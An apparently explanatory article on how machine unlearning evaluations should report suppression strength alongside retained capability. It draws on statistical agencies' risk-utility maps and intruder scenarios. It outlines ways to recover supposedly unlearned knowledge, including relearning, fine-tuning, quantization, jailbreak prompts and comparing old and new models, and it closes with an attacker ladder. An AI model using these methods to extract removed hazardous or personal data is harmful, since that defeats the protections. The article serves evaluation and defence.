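# Reporting suppression strength and retained capability together in unlearning evaluations

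## What unlearning evaluations measure and how results are reported today

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer shows in it, without retraining it from scratch. Concept erasure, a related practice, removes one attribute or concept, either from the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes from its input before producing an answer) or from what an image generator can draw. For example, an engineer might erase gender from the way a hiring model encodes a résumé, or a living painter's style from an image generator. In both practices, the engineer wants to remove the target and keep everything else intact, and so has two quantities to measure. Recovery is how much of the targeted knowledge someone can still get out of the model, so low recovery means strong suppression. Retained capability is how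 well the model still does what it should keep doing.

Demand for unlearning comes from privacy law, copyright and safety. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) aims to satisfy narrow requests based on that right, each about a single person. A model may also recite copyrighted books or explain steps toward a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives all three as reasons to unlearn. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) considers businesses that fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own documents, then lose a customer and must remove that customer's material. The clean remedy in every case is to delete the documents and train again,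 but for a large model this is far too expensive to do on request.

An unlearning experiment starts with a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data whose influence should be kept. These are the standard definitions, as given in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025). Sometimes the forget set is obvious, as with one person's records, but for a field such as biosecurity someone has to assemble it. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a textbook-style forget set given only the field's name.

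Unlearning is judged against a retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set. This model still answers questions about what it never saw. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, asked models about a fictional author's parents. The original model, which had trained on his biography, answered that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The retrained reference, which had never seen the biography, answered just as fluently that the father was a doctor and the mother a military officer. Good unlearning should likewise leave a model ignorant of the forget set but still fluent. A model that does worse on the target than the reference, for instance by producing gibberish, has over-forgotten.

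Almost nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model as a reference. Researchers instead work at a small scale, fine-tuning one copy of a model on some new text and a second copy, the reference, on the same text minus the forget set. When the model learned the knowledge during its original training, they use a known target instead, such as the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

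### Why the two goals conflict

A model's loss on a text is the penalty it pays for predicting that text badly, and ordinary training lowers it. The simplest unlearning objective raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Training then minimizes

−L(forget) + λ × L(retain)

where λ is a number that the experimenter picks. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, use this objective with λ at 1, and Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give the general form, in which other forget losses can take the place of the first term. A large λ here protects the retain set and so makes for gentle forgetting. The convention varies, though: Shkabrii and colleagues attach λ to the forget term, and in their work a large λ means harsh forgetting.

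Forgetting and retention conflict when their gradients overlap. If f is the gradient of the forget loss (the direction of change in the model's weights that raises it fastest) and r is the gradient of the retain loss, one small training step moves the weights along f − λr, where λ is the weight given to retention. To a first approximation, the forget loss then changes in proportion to |f|² − λ(f·r), and the retain loss in proportion to f·r − λ|r|². If the forget and retain sets have nothing in common, f·r is zero and the forgetting part of the step doesn't affect the retain loss. If they overlap, f·r is positive and both expressions fall as λ grows, so each gain for the retain set reduces forgetting.

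There is still a range of safe values for λ. It must be below |f|²/(f·r) for the forget loss to rise, and at least (f·r)/|r|² to keep the retain loss from rising. The upper limit is 1/cos² θ times the lower one, where θ is the angle between f and r. If cos θ is 0.1, the upper limit is 100 times the lower one, so almost any sensible λ will work. If cos θ is 0.9, it is only about 1.2 times the lower one.

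Real requests tend to involve closely related forget and retain data, since whoever wants one person forgotten usually wants similar people kept. Shkabrii and colleagues tested a version of this with 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major. They tried to make a model forget the occupations of 256 of them and keep the majors. RMU, a widely used method that pushes the model's representations of forget-set text toward a random vector, reduced accuracy on the occupations to roughly chance but also cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%. Their own method, PINT, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%, so the damage depends on the method as well as the request.

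An experiment by Yang and colleagues on hazardous biology shows the effect of λ. The original model scored 63.70% on questions about the hazardous material and 58.10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Raising the forget loss with no retain term (λ at zero) lowered these scores to 24.65% and 25.25%, about the same as guessing. When they added a term that tied the model to its original behavior on retained text, it scored 62.77% and 57.29%, so it kept nearly all of its general knowledge but forgot very little of the hazardous material. Neither model is of much use, and a range of others lies between them.

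Each λ gives a different model. The learning rate and the number of training steps also affect the result, particularly because the forget loss has no upper bound. Fan and colleagues note that plain gradient ascent on this loss often continues until the model collapses. We call any such adjustable quantity a strength setting. An operating point is one version of the model, made at one strength setting, together with its recovery and retained capability.

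### What the common benchmarks count

Three public benchmarks supply most of the numbers in this literature.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on a chosen few of those authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes forgetting as closeness to a reference model retrained without the chosen few, and utility as performance on the other fictional authors, real writers and facts about the world.

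*MUSE* (2024) tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 wrote the questions so that common knowledge alone would not be enough to answer them. The benchmark counts a text as forgotten if the model no longer recites it, no longer answers questions about it, and shows no statistical sign of having trained on it. It measures utility as the model's score on questions about retained text.

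*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses expert-curated multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Lower accuracy on those questions counts as forgetting, with the accuracy of random guessing as the target, and accuracy on general tests such as MMLU counts as utility.

### The usual results table

Most papers turn these measurements into a table with one row per method, a forgetting column with a downward arrow and a utility column with an upward one. Sometimes one row wins both columns. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a method called UUE has lower accuracy than RMU on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU, so at those two settings at least, UUE is ahead. The awkward case, and a common one, looks like this invented example, in which the original model scored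 64% on the forget-set questions and 58% on the general exam:

| Method | Accuracy on forget-set questions (lower is better) | Accuracy on a general exam (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 51% |
| B | 38% | 57% |

Method A forgets more than Method B but retains less, and the table doesn't show which method offers the better trade-off. Suppose the experimenter had run A more gently, so that its accuracy on the forget-set questions rose to B's 38%. If its exam score then recovered to 58%, A would be the better method at that level of forgetting, and its row in the table would merely reflect a harsh setting. If the score recovered only to 53%, B would be better. If it recovered to exactly 57%, the two methods might offer the same trade-off, measured at different settings.

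Even for choosing between these two finished models, the scores are not enough. A allows eight points less recovery than B but scores six points lower on the exam, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the model is for. A firm removing a former customer's files might well choose B, while the developer of a public model who worries about pathogens would probably choose A. Both recovery figures also come from asking only the benchmark's own questions. Someone who rewords them, or trains the model a little further, may recover more against one method than the other.

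Khan and colleagues encountered this problem with real methods. On one TOFU task, 38.13% of their recovery prompts succeeded against a method called GRU, compared with 46.83% against their own method, GraphSU. But GRU's perplexity on retained text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it, where 1 is perfect) was 79.11, while GraphSU's was 3.27. They ruled out any method whose perplexity exceeded 10. That cutoff is sensible and excludes this GRU model, but a single GRU result can't show how the method would have performed with less aggressive unlearning.

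### Reporting practice in eight recent works

Recent papers test unlearning with several kinds of attack. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. Relearning briefly trains the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material to see how fast the rest comes back. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, which can accidentally undo unlearning. A linear probe is a simple classifier used to test whether the forgotten text can be recovered from the model's internal representations. The table below lists what eight works from 2025 and 2026 report in their main experiments.

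| Work | Operating points per method | Attacks tested | Single score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorna and colleagues, June 2025 | One, chosen from 27 tuning trials | Membership inference; relearning and quantization only to check the metrics | Yes, a harmonic mean |
| Zhu and colleagues, August 2025 | Average of the best three settings; curves for two cases | None beyond benchmark questions | Yes, forgetting and utility weighted equally |
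| Fan and colleagues, October 2025 | One | Relearning, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, quantization, jailbreak prompts | No, separate averages for forgetting and utility |
| Yang and colleagues, February 2026 | One, the best found; three values of one setting for their own method | One role-play prompt | Yes, a sum |
| Liu and colleagues, April 2026 | One | None beyond held-out questions | Yes, distance from an ideal point, plus a mark for rows that no other row beats on both measures |
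| Khan and colleagues, August 2026 | One per type of deletion | Paraphrases, aliases, fill-in-the-blank and similar prompts | No, a limit on perplexity instead |
| Zehavi and colleagues, September 2026 | A sweep, for methods with an adjustable intervention strength | Paraphrases, text extraction, privacy leakage | No |
| Shkabrii and colleagues, November 2026 | A sweep, about 2,400 settings across all methods and benchmarks | Linear probe at one setting per method; a statistical test for planted data | Yes, area under the trade-off curve |

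Five of the eight show one operating point per method, and only the two most recent build their main comparison on a sweep. A single point can still come from careful work, as when Dorna and colleagues gave every method the same 27 trials and released the resulting models. But their table shows only one selected result per method, and they warn that the selection rule can change which method ranks first. The computing time needed for a sweep partly explains why most report a single point. Shkabrii and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to run 2,400 settings, for models of at most 7 billion parameters.

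The attack column is more uneven. Two works report results only for ordinary questions, and a third adds a single role-play prompt. Of the eight, only Fan and colleagues compare methods after further training of the unlearned model. In their tests, both relearning and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brought back forgotten knowledge, and relearning brought back more. Rewording the questions is a much weaker attack, but it raised scores on supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold in work by Doshi and Stickland, cited by Dorna and colleagues. Shkabrii and colleagues used a probe, but only at the setting where each method came closest to the retrained reference, so their sweep does not show how the probe's success changes with suppression strength.

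Five works also merge forgetting and utility into one figure. Yang and colleagues add the points a model loses on the hazardous questions to the change in its MMLU score, so a point lost on MMLU cancels a point of forgetting. Their model with no retain term, which was reduced to guessing on both exams, scores 6.20, and the barely altered model scores 0.12. They print pass and fail marks beside the sum, and each of these models fails on one of the two measures, but a reader who ranked by the sum alone would prefer the model that guesses on both exams.

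The eight works are a small, non-random sample, and all of them study language models rather than image generators. If anything, the sample probably leans toward careful reporting, because Dorna and Fan and their colleagues set out to improve evaluation. The counts are a poor guide to exact shares across the field, though Shkabrii and colleagues make the same complaint about the field, that comparisons "typically rely on a single checkpoint per method", where a checkpoint is one saved version of a model.

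Researchers report one operating point per unlearning method. They measure recovery against one weak attacker, often someone who only asks the benchmark's questions, and combine suppression strength and retained capability into one number. These reports lack the kind of chart that statistical agencies use, called an R-U map, which plots disclosure risk against data utility.

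## How statistical agencies chart disclosure risk against data utility

The R-U map comes from statistical disclosure control, the methods agencies use to alter data before release so that nobody can identify the people in it or infer details about them. Agencies have to publish because governments, businesses and researchers depend on their figures. They have also promised confidentiality, and in the United States, Title 13 of the U.S. Code forbids the Census Bureau from releasing anything that reveals information about a particular respondent. Deleting names is not enough, since an attacker can match what remains (age, town, occupation) against a voter roll or marketing database that includes names. Agencies therefore also round incomes, swap values between records, release only a sample, or add random noise. Altering the data more gives more protection but makes the data less useful to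 honest users.

*Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) presents the R-U map as a way to choose how much to blur the data. Each setting of a protection method gives one point, with a disclosure risk R and a data utility U, and changing the setting traces out a curve. The attacker considered here has legitimate access to the released file and uses it to learn about an individual. The map does not cover break-ins to the agency's computers.

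### A housing survey with added noise

The first map uses an experiment by Kim and Winkler on 64,998 records from the 1993 Annual Housing Survey. Kim and Winkler added noise whose variance was λ² times that of the data, so a larger λ means stronger protection. (This λ is unrelated to the weight λ in the unlearning objective.) They then chose 771 records with unusual combinations of categories and tried to match each one to its noisy version, using the original file as the attacker's outside information.

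Risk on this map is the share of the 771 records that the attacker matches correctly. Duncan and colleagues measured utility as 1/(1+λ²), assuming a user who wants to estimate an average. This measure is proportional to the precision of that estimate and equals 1 for unaltered data.

The noise level, λ², runs from 0.0049 to 0.2333 and then jumps to 9. Utility falls from nearly 1 to 0.81 as the noise rises to 0.2333. At 9 it is 0.1, so the user has lost 90% of the precision. Yet risk stays between 0.10 and 0.17 across the whole chart, and even at the highest noise level the attacker still identifies about one target in ten. Duncan and colleagues conclude that there is little value in raising λ² beyond about 0.2. The map has no points between 0.2333 and 9, but this hardly matters, since less noise is unlikely to protect people better than more noise.

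The risk probably stays high because the noise alters numbers, while these records stood out for their unusual categories. The test was also deliberately severe. Few real attackers would have the original file, and most respondents are less conspicuous than these 771.

### Deriving the curve

For a single variable, such as income, the map follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose a survey covers n people from a population with mean μ and variance σ², and the agency adds independent noise with variance λ² to each person's value. An honest user estimates μ by averaging the released values. The mean squared error of that average is (σ² + λ²)/n, and Duncan and colleagues define utility as its reciprocal:

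U = n / (σ² + λ²)

The attacker wants one person's value, and risk is the reciprocal of the attacker's mean squared error. If the attacker can link the target to a particular record, the value in that record is wrong only by the noise, so

R = 1 / λ²

An attacker who cannot make the link can still guess the released average. That guess has two sources of error: the average itself is off by (σ² + λ²)/n, and the target differs from the population mean by an amount whose square is σ² for a typical person. Adding these and taking the reciprocal gives

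R = n / ((n+1)σ² + λ²)

Suppose there are 200 people, the variance is 1 and the risk limit is 5. The risk from the linking attacker is within the limit if 1/λ² is at most 5, so λ² must be at least 0.2. Utility then falls from 200 to 200/1.2, or about 167. (The paper reports a noise level of 0.21 and a utility of 165.) For the attacker who cannot link, the risk without any noise is 200/201, just under 1, so the agency can release the data unchanged.

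The noise therefore reduces the data's utility by a sixth. The agency needs it only if attackers can find the right record, so other ways to prevent linking are valuable. For instance, if the agency releases only a sample, even a perfect match with an outside database may point to the wrong person.

### The attacker's best response

An attacker who has found the right record doesn't have to believe it. With enough noise, the released average is a better guess than the target's own released value. The switch pays when 1/λ² is smaller than n/((n+1)σ² + λ²), which rearranges to

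λ² > σ²(n+1)/(n−1)

In the example this threshold is 201/199, or about 1.01. Suppose the agency raises λ² from 1 to 3. The attacker switches from reading the linked record to using the average, so risk falls only from 1 to 0.98, while utility halves from 100 to 50. If the agency assumed that the attacker would keep reading the linked record, it would wrongly calculate that risk had fallen to 0.33.

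The attacker can do better still by combining the two guesses. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (Bell, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) defines risk for an attacker who knows how the agency alters the data and, after seeing the release, chooses the guess with the lowest expected loss. For normally distributed data and squared error, that guess is a weighted average of the linked value and the overall mean, and the risk is about 1/σ² + 1/λ². Under this stricter definition, meeting the limit of 5 requires a λ² of 0.25, which lowers utility to 160.

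Attackers may also know different things. Duncan and colleagues consider one who can't link records but knows that the target is at the 99th percentile of the population, and who therefore guesses the 99th percentile of the released values. Noise spreads those values out, so this guess lands too high. For normally distributed data the mean squared error is about

c(σ² + λ²) + z²(√(σ² + λ²) − σ)²

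The first term is ordinary sampling error, with c about 0.07 for 200 people. The second is the error from the spreading, where z is 2.33, the distance from the mean to the 99th percentile in standard deviations. Putting numbers into the formulas gives this table:

| Noise λ² | Utility | Risk if the attacker reads the linked record | Risk if the attacker knows the target's percentile | Risk if the attacker guesses the average for a typical person |
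|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 182 | 10 | 11.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 167 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The curves for the linking attacker and the percentile attacker cross at a noise level (λ²) of about 0.9. Over the range in the table, knowing the percentile is more useful to an attacker than having the record only below that level. An agency that tested only the linking attacker would stop at 0.2, believing it had met its limit, when the disclosure risk from the percentile attacker was still 7.5. Keeping both risks below 5 takes a noise level of about 0.3, which reduces utility to about 153. Duncan and colleagues advise agencies to take the attacker's position and protect against the worst case, so the curve to use is the highest one at each noise level.

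This works only for attacks that someone has thought of. *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023) recounts that agencies long underestimated the risk from published tables because they did not consider reconstruction, in which an attacker combines many tables to work out the individual records behind them. Their assessments had focused on simpler attacks, such as subtracting one table from another.

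### A survey of teachers' incomes

Real data rarely fit the formulas, so Duncan and colleagues also show how to build a map by simulation. They used the household incomes of part-time private school teachers from a US survey of 1994–95. The incomes ranged from $2,000 to $95,200, with a mean of $20,100. They added noise, replaced any negative result with zero, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. For each level, they calculated how far off the attacker and the honest user would be on average.

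They set the risk limit at 4 × 10⁻⁸, or 1/5,000², which corresponds to a typical error of $5,000 in the attacker's guess. If the attacker knows that the target has the highest income in the sample and guesses the highest released value, noise equal to 12% of the variance of the incomes is enough to meet the limit, and the data keep 89% of their utility.

If the target has the lowest income, no amount of noise brings the risk down to the limit. The attacker guesses the lowest released value. That value can't be below zero and the true income is only $2,000, so even with heavy noise the guess is off by about $2,000 at most. An error of that size corresponds to a risk of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, six times the limit.

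But someone who had never seen the survey could guess just as accurately that the poorest part-time teacher's household earned close to nothing, so much of this measured risk doesn't come from the release. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) makes the general point that an absolute level of risk is useful only when compared with something else. One option is to compare the attacker's beliefs before and after the release. Another is a counterfactual comparison between what the attacker can infer from the actual release and from one made without the target's record. The additive-noise example also needs a baseline. Its risk never falls much below 1, however much noise the agency adds, because anyone who knows the average can guess a typical person's value that well.

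### Comparing protection methods

A single map can show curves for different methods. In the teacher survey, Duncan and colleagues compared applying equal noise to every record with doubling the noise variance for incomes above $35,000. Against an attacker who knew that the target was at the 99th percentile, the second method met the risk limit with higher utility because it put the extra noise on the vulnerable records.

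Often the comparison is less clear. Shlomo (2010), in *Releasing Microdata*, drew a sample of 7,537 people from Israeli census data and protected their place of residence in two ways. Recoding merged 85 locality codes into 30. Random perturbation kept all 85 codes but gave each one a 30% chance of changing. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Original sample | Recoding | Random perturbation |
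|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of correct matches by an attacker | 1,026 | 572 | 715 |
| Change in association between locality and occupation | – | −32.7% | −7.5% |
| Change in variation of average income between localities | – | −44.4% | −8.9% |

Recoding protects against disclosure better, but perturbation preserves more utility, so neither dominates the other. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2025) defines one release as dominating another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The releases that no other release dominates form the frontier. Both of Shlomo's methods are on it, but each appears at only one setting, so readers can't tell how the methods compare at other settings, as with a typical unlearning table. Agencies' charts can show several settings for each method, but agencies don't always plot them.

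The choice of utility measure can matter as much as the method, because a level of noise that is harmless to one analysis can mislead another. In *Database Security and Confidentiality* (2004), Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes considered a user who fits a straight line to two variables. If the agency adds noise to both variables that matches their correlation, the estimated slope is as accurate as before. If it adds noise only to the explanatory variable, the slope shrinks on average by a factor of 1/(1+λ²), or to 83% of its true value when λ² is 0.2.

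An agency that maps each measure of risk against each measure of utility soon has too many maps. Thees and colleagues note that five measures of risk and five of utility would require 25. Averaging each group of five reduces these to one map, but the releases on the frontier can then change with the scale of each measure. Checking dominance on all ten measures separately avoids the scaling problem, but almost no release beats another on every measure, so nearly all of them end up on the frontier.

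### Stating risk and utility as a sample size

A utility of 167 or a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁸ is hard to interpret on its own. Little, Elliot and Allmendinger (2022), in *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data*, therefore express both as sample sizes. They ask how large a random sample of the real data would be as useful as a given protected dataset, and how large a sample would be as risky. Statistical agencies commonly release random samples of census records, usually of less than 10%, and have long experience of what such samples are good for.

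They tested this on synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones. They drew samples of real records from census files for Fiji and for parts of the United Kingdom, Canada and Rwanda, taking 100 samples at each of many sizes between 0.1% and 99%. They measured risk and utility for every sample to produce a reference curve, then found where each synthetic dataset fell relative to it. Their attacker knows that the target is in the data, knows three to six facts such as age, sex and marital status, and wants to learn another, such as religion. Risk is how far the attacker's success rate exceeds that of guessing from the overall distribution.

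For Canada, synthetic data from Synthpop were as useful as a 20–30% sample of the real data but only as risky as a 2–3% sample, which is a very good trade-off. For the United Kingdom, Synthpop's output matched a 10–20% sample on both measures, so releasing a real sample would have done about as well. Another program, CTGAN, produced UK data as useful as a 0.25–0.5% sample but as risky as a 2–3% sample, so an agency would do better to release a small real sample.

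These equivalences probably understate the risk of releasing real samples, because the risk measure leaves out the chance that someone could identify the real people in them. The census files were themselves samples, so the results may not hold for a full population.

Some of the risks were negative. One program, DataSynthesizer, can apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. The Rwandan data it produced at its strictest setting had a risk of −0.40, which means an attacker who trusted the data would do worse than one who guessed from the overall distribution. A sensible attacker would ignore such data, so the real risk is zero; an over-forgotten model is in a similar position.

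### Whether the map can guide a decision

The best-known objection to the map comes from Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011), whose paper *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* is subtitled "How to think, but not how to act". They accept that the framework is a powerful guide to thinking about the problem, but argue that it does not give agencies a sound basis for decisions. They support this with the cases of transparency, tables and survey weights.

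In the additive-noise example, publishing λ² changes both risk and utility. Honest users can correct their analyses for the noise, but the percentile attacker can also correct for the spreading that made the guess too high. A map drawn assuming λ² is secret therefore no longer applies once the agency publishes it. Bell and colleagues note that agencies often keep the details of their methods secret, so users cannot judge how uncertain the released figures are.

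For tables, risk itself is hard to measure. Cox's conference paper from the same year, *Disclosure Risk and Data Quality*, examines a common rule that treats any nonzero count below a threshold, such as 5, as a disclosure. Suppose a table shows that 90 of the 100 people in a group share some trait, and it has no nonzero counts below the threshold. The table passes, yet anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group can infer the trait with 90% confidence. If only two of the 100 have the trait, the table fails, although the same inference would be right just 2% of the time. The rule protects against an attacker looking for any rare person to expose, but not against one targeting a particular person. An agency that used it for the risk axis would therefore leave out the risk to a targeted person.

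Agencies usually choose a point on the map by fixing a limit on risk and taking the release with the highest utility under it, as in the examples above. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), law or good practice sets the maximum risk, and users' needs set the minimum utility. Without that minimum, an agency could eliminate risk by publishing nothing.

Bell and colleagues instead weigh risk against utility with a single trade-off parameter, and regard the usual limit on risk as another form of the same choice. In the 200-person example with a linking attacker, a limit of 5 leads to the same noise level as a trade-off parameter of about 5.6 units of utility per unit of risk.

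Thees and colleagues mention a third option, the knee of the curve, where accepting more risk starts to add much less utility. Choosing the knee still requires outside judgment, because its position depends on how one draws the axes. If Duncan and colleagues had plotted the two mean squared errors rather than their reciprocals, the curve for the linking attacker would have been a straight line, with no knee.

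Cox and colleagues are right that the decision rests on something outside the map, since an agency cannot read off a chart whether a $5,000 error is enough protection for a teacher. But the map does show how much utility the data would lose under each answer, and an agency that learns its limit would destroy most of the data's value may reconsider the limit or look for another method. The objection matters less for research reports, because a researcher can publish the whole curve and let readers set the limit, while an agency has to release one dataset.

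### The same map for unlearning

An unlearning researcher can draw this map with recovery as the risk and retained capability as the utility. Shkabrii and colleagues draw frontiers similar to this map. To compare them across benchmarks, they rescale forgetting to run from 0 for the original model to 1 for the retrained reference, and express utility as a fraction of the original model's. This makes the values on both axes interpretable, much as the equivalent sample does. But they cap forgetting at 1, so a model that forgets more than the reference gets the same forgetting score as one that matches it.

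Differential privacy also has a counterpart in certified unlearning, which *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) defines as requiring a method's output to be close in distribution to the retrained reference. The paper proves that a method working from the forget set alone can't always achieve this while keeping the model useful.

The largest difference is that an attacker who holds a model's weights can train it further, whereas a released dataset stays as it is. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports that some unlearned models perform much like the retrained reference but relearn the forgotten data more easily. The table below matches each element of the agencies' practice to its counterpart in unlearning.

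| Statistical disclosure control | Unlearning | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential records | Forget set | A target such as "biosecurity" has no fixed list of records |
| Disclosure risk | Recovery | Simple noise has a formula for risk; recovery comes from running attacks, and a better attack may recover more |
| Data utility | Retained capability | An agency can check released figures against the originals; a general-purpose model has no complete list of outputs to check |
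| Noise variance | Strength setting | Noise lowers utility smoothly; harsher unlearning can make a model collapse, and several settings interact |
| Attacker with the released file and outside data | Attacker model | An attacker with the weights can train the model further |
| What an attacker could infer without the target's record | Retrained reference | Removing one record from a file is cheap; retraining a large model is not |
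| Legal or customary limit on risk | Limit on recovery | The GDPR's right to erasure comes with no numerical limit for a model |
| Equivalent sample of real data | Model trained with a known share of the forget set | Each share needs its own training run |
| Differential privacy | Certified unlearning | An agency can build the guarantee into a release; an unlearning method starts from a model that has already seen the data |

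## Stating the target and the attackers

A recovery figure depends on what the attacker wants and how hard the attacker tries. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) questioned four unlearned models about the forgotten facts. About 3% of the answers revealed the facts when they translated the benchmark's questions into seven other languages, compared with about 77% when they used adversarial prompts in English. The two tests had different scoring rules, which may explain some of the gap, but a paper could accurately report either number as "recovery". The first step in a joint report on suppression and capability is therefore to state what the model should no longer reveal and who will try to extract it.

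### What the model should no longer reveal

The easiest targets to state are particular records, such as a former customer's files. The developer can list them, and a reference model retrained without them shows how often an attacker would be right just by guessing. The statement still has to specify what counts as a successful attack. One attacker may want the contents of the files, while another only wants to know whether a certain person's file was in the training data, which is itself sensitive if the data came from a clinic.

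When the target is a body of knowledge, a set of test questions has to stand in for a list of what to remove. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested unlearned models on hazardous biology with the WMDP questions and with a separate evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Scores on the two tests were correlated (r = 0.64), but the increase in a model's WMDP score after an attack was a poor predictor of its score on the institute's test. A report should therefore name the question set used rather than say that "hazardous biology" was removed.

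The target can also be a behavior, such as helping with harmful requests. A model that has learned to refuse may still hold the knowledge, so a refusal counts as success only if the behavior is the target. Che and colleagues judged attacks on unlearned models by accuracy on the biology questions, and attacks on models trained to refuse by how far the models complied with harmful requests.

### How agencies describe an intruder

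Statistical agencies describe their attackers in scenarios. The UK Anonymisation Network's *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020) builds on a scheme that Elliot and Dale published in 1999. The agency asks what the intruder wants, what skills and other data they have, how they would get access to the release, and which facts would count as a disclosure. From the answers it works out what the intruder probably already knows and could use to find a record. For example, a man looking for his former wife would know her date of birth and occupation. A journalist who wants to embarrass the agency would know less about any one person but would be satisfied with identifying anyone.

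The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organizations to apply the motivated intruder test. Its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes this intruder as reasonably competent, with access to the internet, libraries and public documents, and willing to question people who know the target. Organizations should also consider what the intruder already knows, whether the intruder is after a specific person, and how valuable the data are. For valuable data, such as financial records, they should allow for an intruder who uses specialist equipment or even commits a crime. But they can ignore purely theoretical attacks and consider only the means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, time and available technology.

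What is reasonably likely changes over time. In one of the ICO's examples, a researcher asks a public authority every year for statistics about the participants in a program. The authority releases the statistics for three years but refuses in the fourth, because the program now has fewer participants, a high-profile event has given people a reason to look for them, and the press has published more about them. Recovery figures for AI models need a date for the same reason.

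An untested attack scenario may not convince a court. The UK Department of Health once withheld abortion statistics wherever the count was below ten, because small counts might reveal something about an individual. The ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, challenged this, and in 2011 the High Court decided that the figures were not personal data. According to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013), a key reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the women.

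Tudor and her colleagues at the Office for National Statistics gathered such evidence for the 2011 census by having people attack the tables before publication. The most local tables covered areas with as few as 40 households and 100 residents, so they contained many very small counts. To protect these counts, the office had swapped a small proportion of households with similar ones elsewhere, favoring households that stood out. An intruder who found a count of one couldn't tell whether that person really lived in the area.

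The data were still secret, so the intruders were security-cleared staff and contractors rather than hired outsiders. They could use public information and their own knowledge of people. Their tasks included finding themselves, finding someone they knew, and learning something new about a person from public sources. They stated their confidence in each claim. Tudor and colleagues expected that sufficient protection would make at least most of the claims wrong. The results informed the office's checks on its tables before release. The staff knew the census well, so they probably made better claims than members of the public would have. But the scenario excluded privately held information, so the test can't show what an employer or insurer could have found with it.

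A successful attack's recovery rate depends on the scenario. Netflix once published film ratings from 500,000 subscribers without their names. Tudor and colleagues recount that researchers identified two of the subscribers by comparing the ratings with public reviews by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database. The researchers had identified 0.0004% of the subscribers but several percent of the people they were looking for, and the second figure is the relevant one for someone who posts film reviews in public.

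### A ladder of attackers for AI models

An AI developer can describe attackers in the same way, by their access, knowledge and budget:

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Budget | Where this is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks ordinary questions | The normal user interface | A name or topic to ask about | A few queries | Any model with users |
| Rephrases questions or writes adversarial prompts | The normal user interface | Some familiarity with published attacks | Many queries, perhaps with a second model to write them | Any model open to the public |
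| Fine-tunes through an interface | A service that trains the provider's model on customers' data | Some training text, not necessarily about the target | A modest fee | Commercial models sold with fine-tuning |
| Holds the weights | A full copy of the model | How to run and train models | Rented computing time | Downloadable models, and closed models after a leak or theft |
| Holds the old and new models | Both versions, as weights or through an interface | That a deletion took place | As for the attackers above, depending on access | Downloadable models updated after a deletion; online services whose earlier answers people have saved |

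The attackers generally get stronger down the table, but the order isn't strict. A subscriber who saved a service's old answers can compare two versions of the model without the weights of either. Designing some adversarial prompts requires a copy of the weights, but the prompts then work through the normal interface. Someone with the weights can also search the internal representations for an erased concept, an attack that matters most for concept erasure.

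If the target is hazardous knowledge, an attacker who has the original model doesn't need the unlearned one, since the original will answer the questions. If the target is personal records, the unlearned model is useful too, because comparing it with the original can show which part of the vast training text someone wanted removed. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an attacker recovered deleted data from the differences between the two models.

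Brimhall and colleagues' own attacker has access to even more, including the original model, the training data, the forget set and the unlearning algorithm. This attacker only has to distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained reference, and it succeeded against every method they tested on image classifiers. The methods must therefore leave traces, but the result doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a deleted image from those traces.

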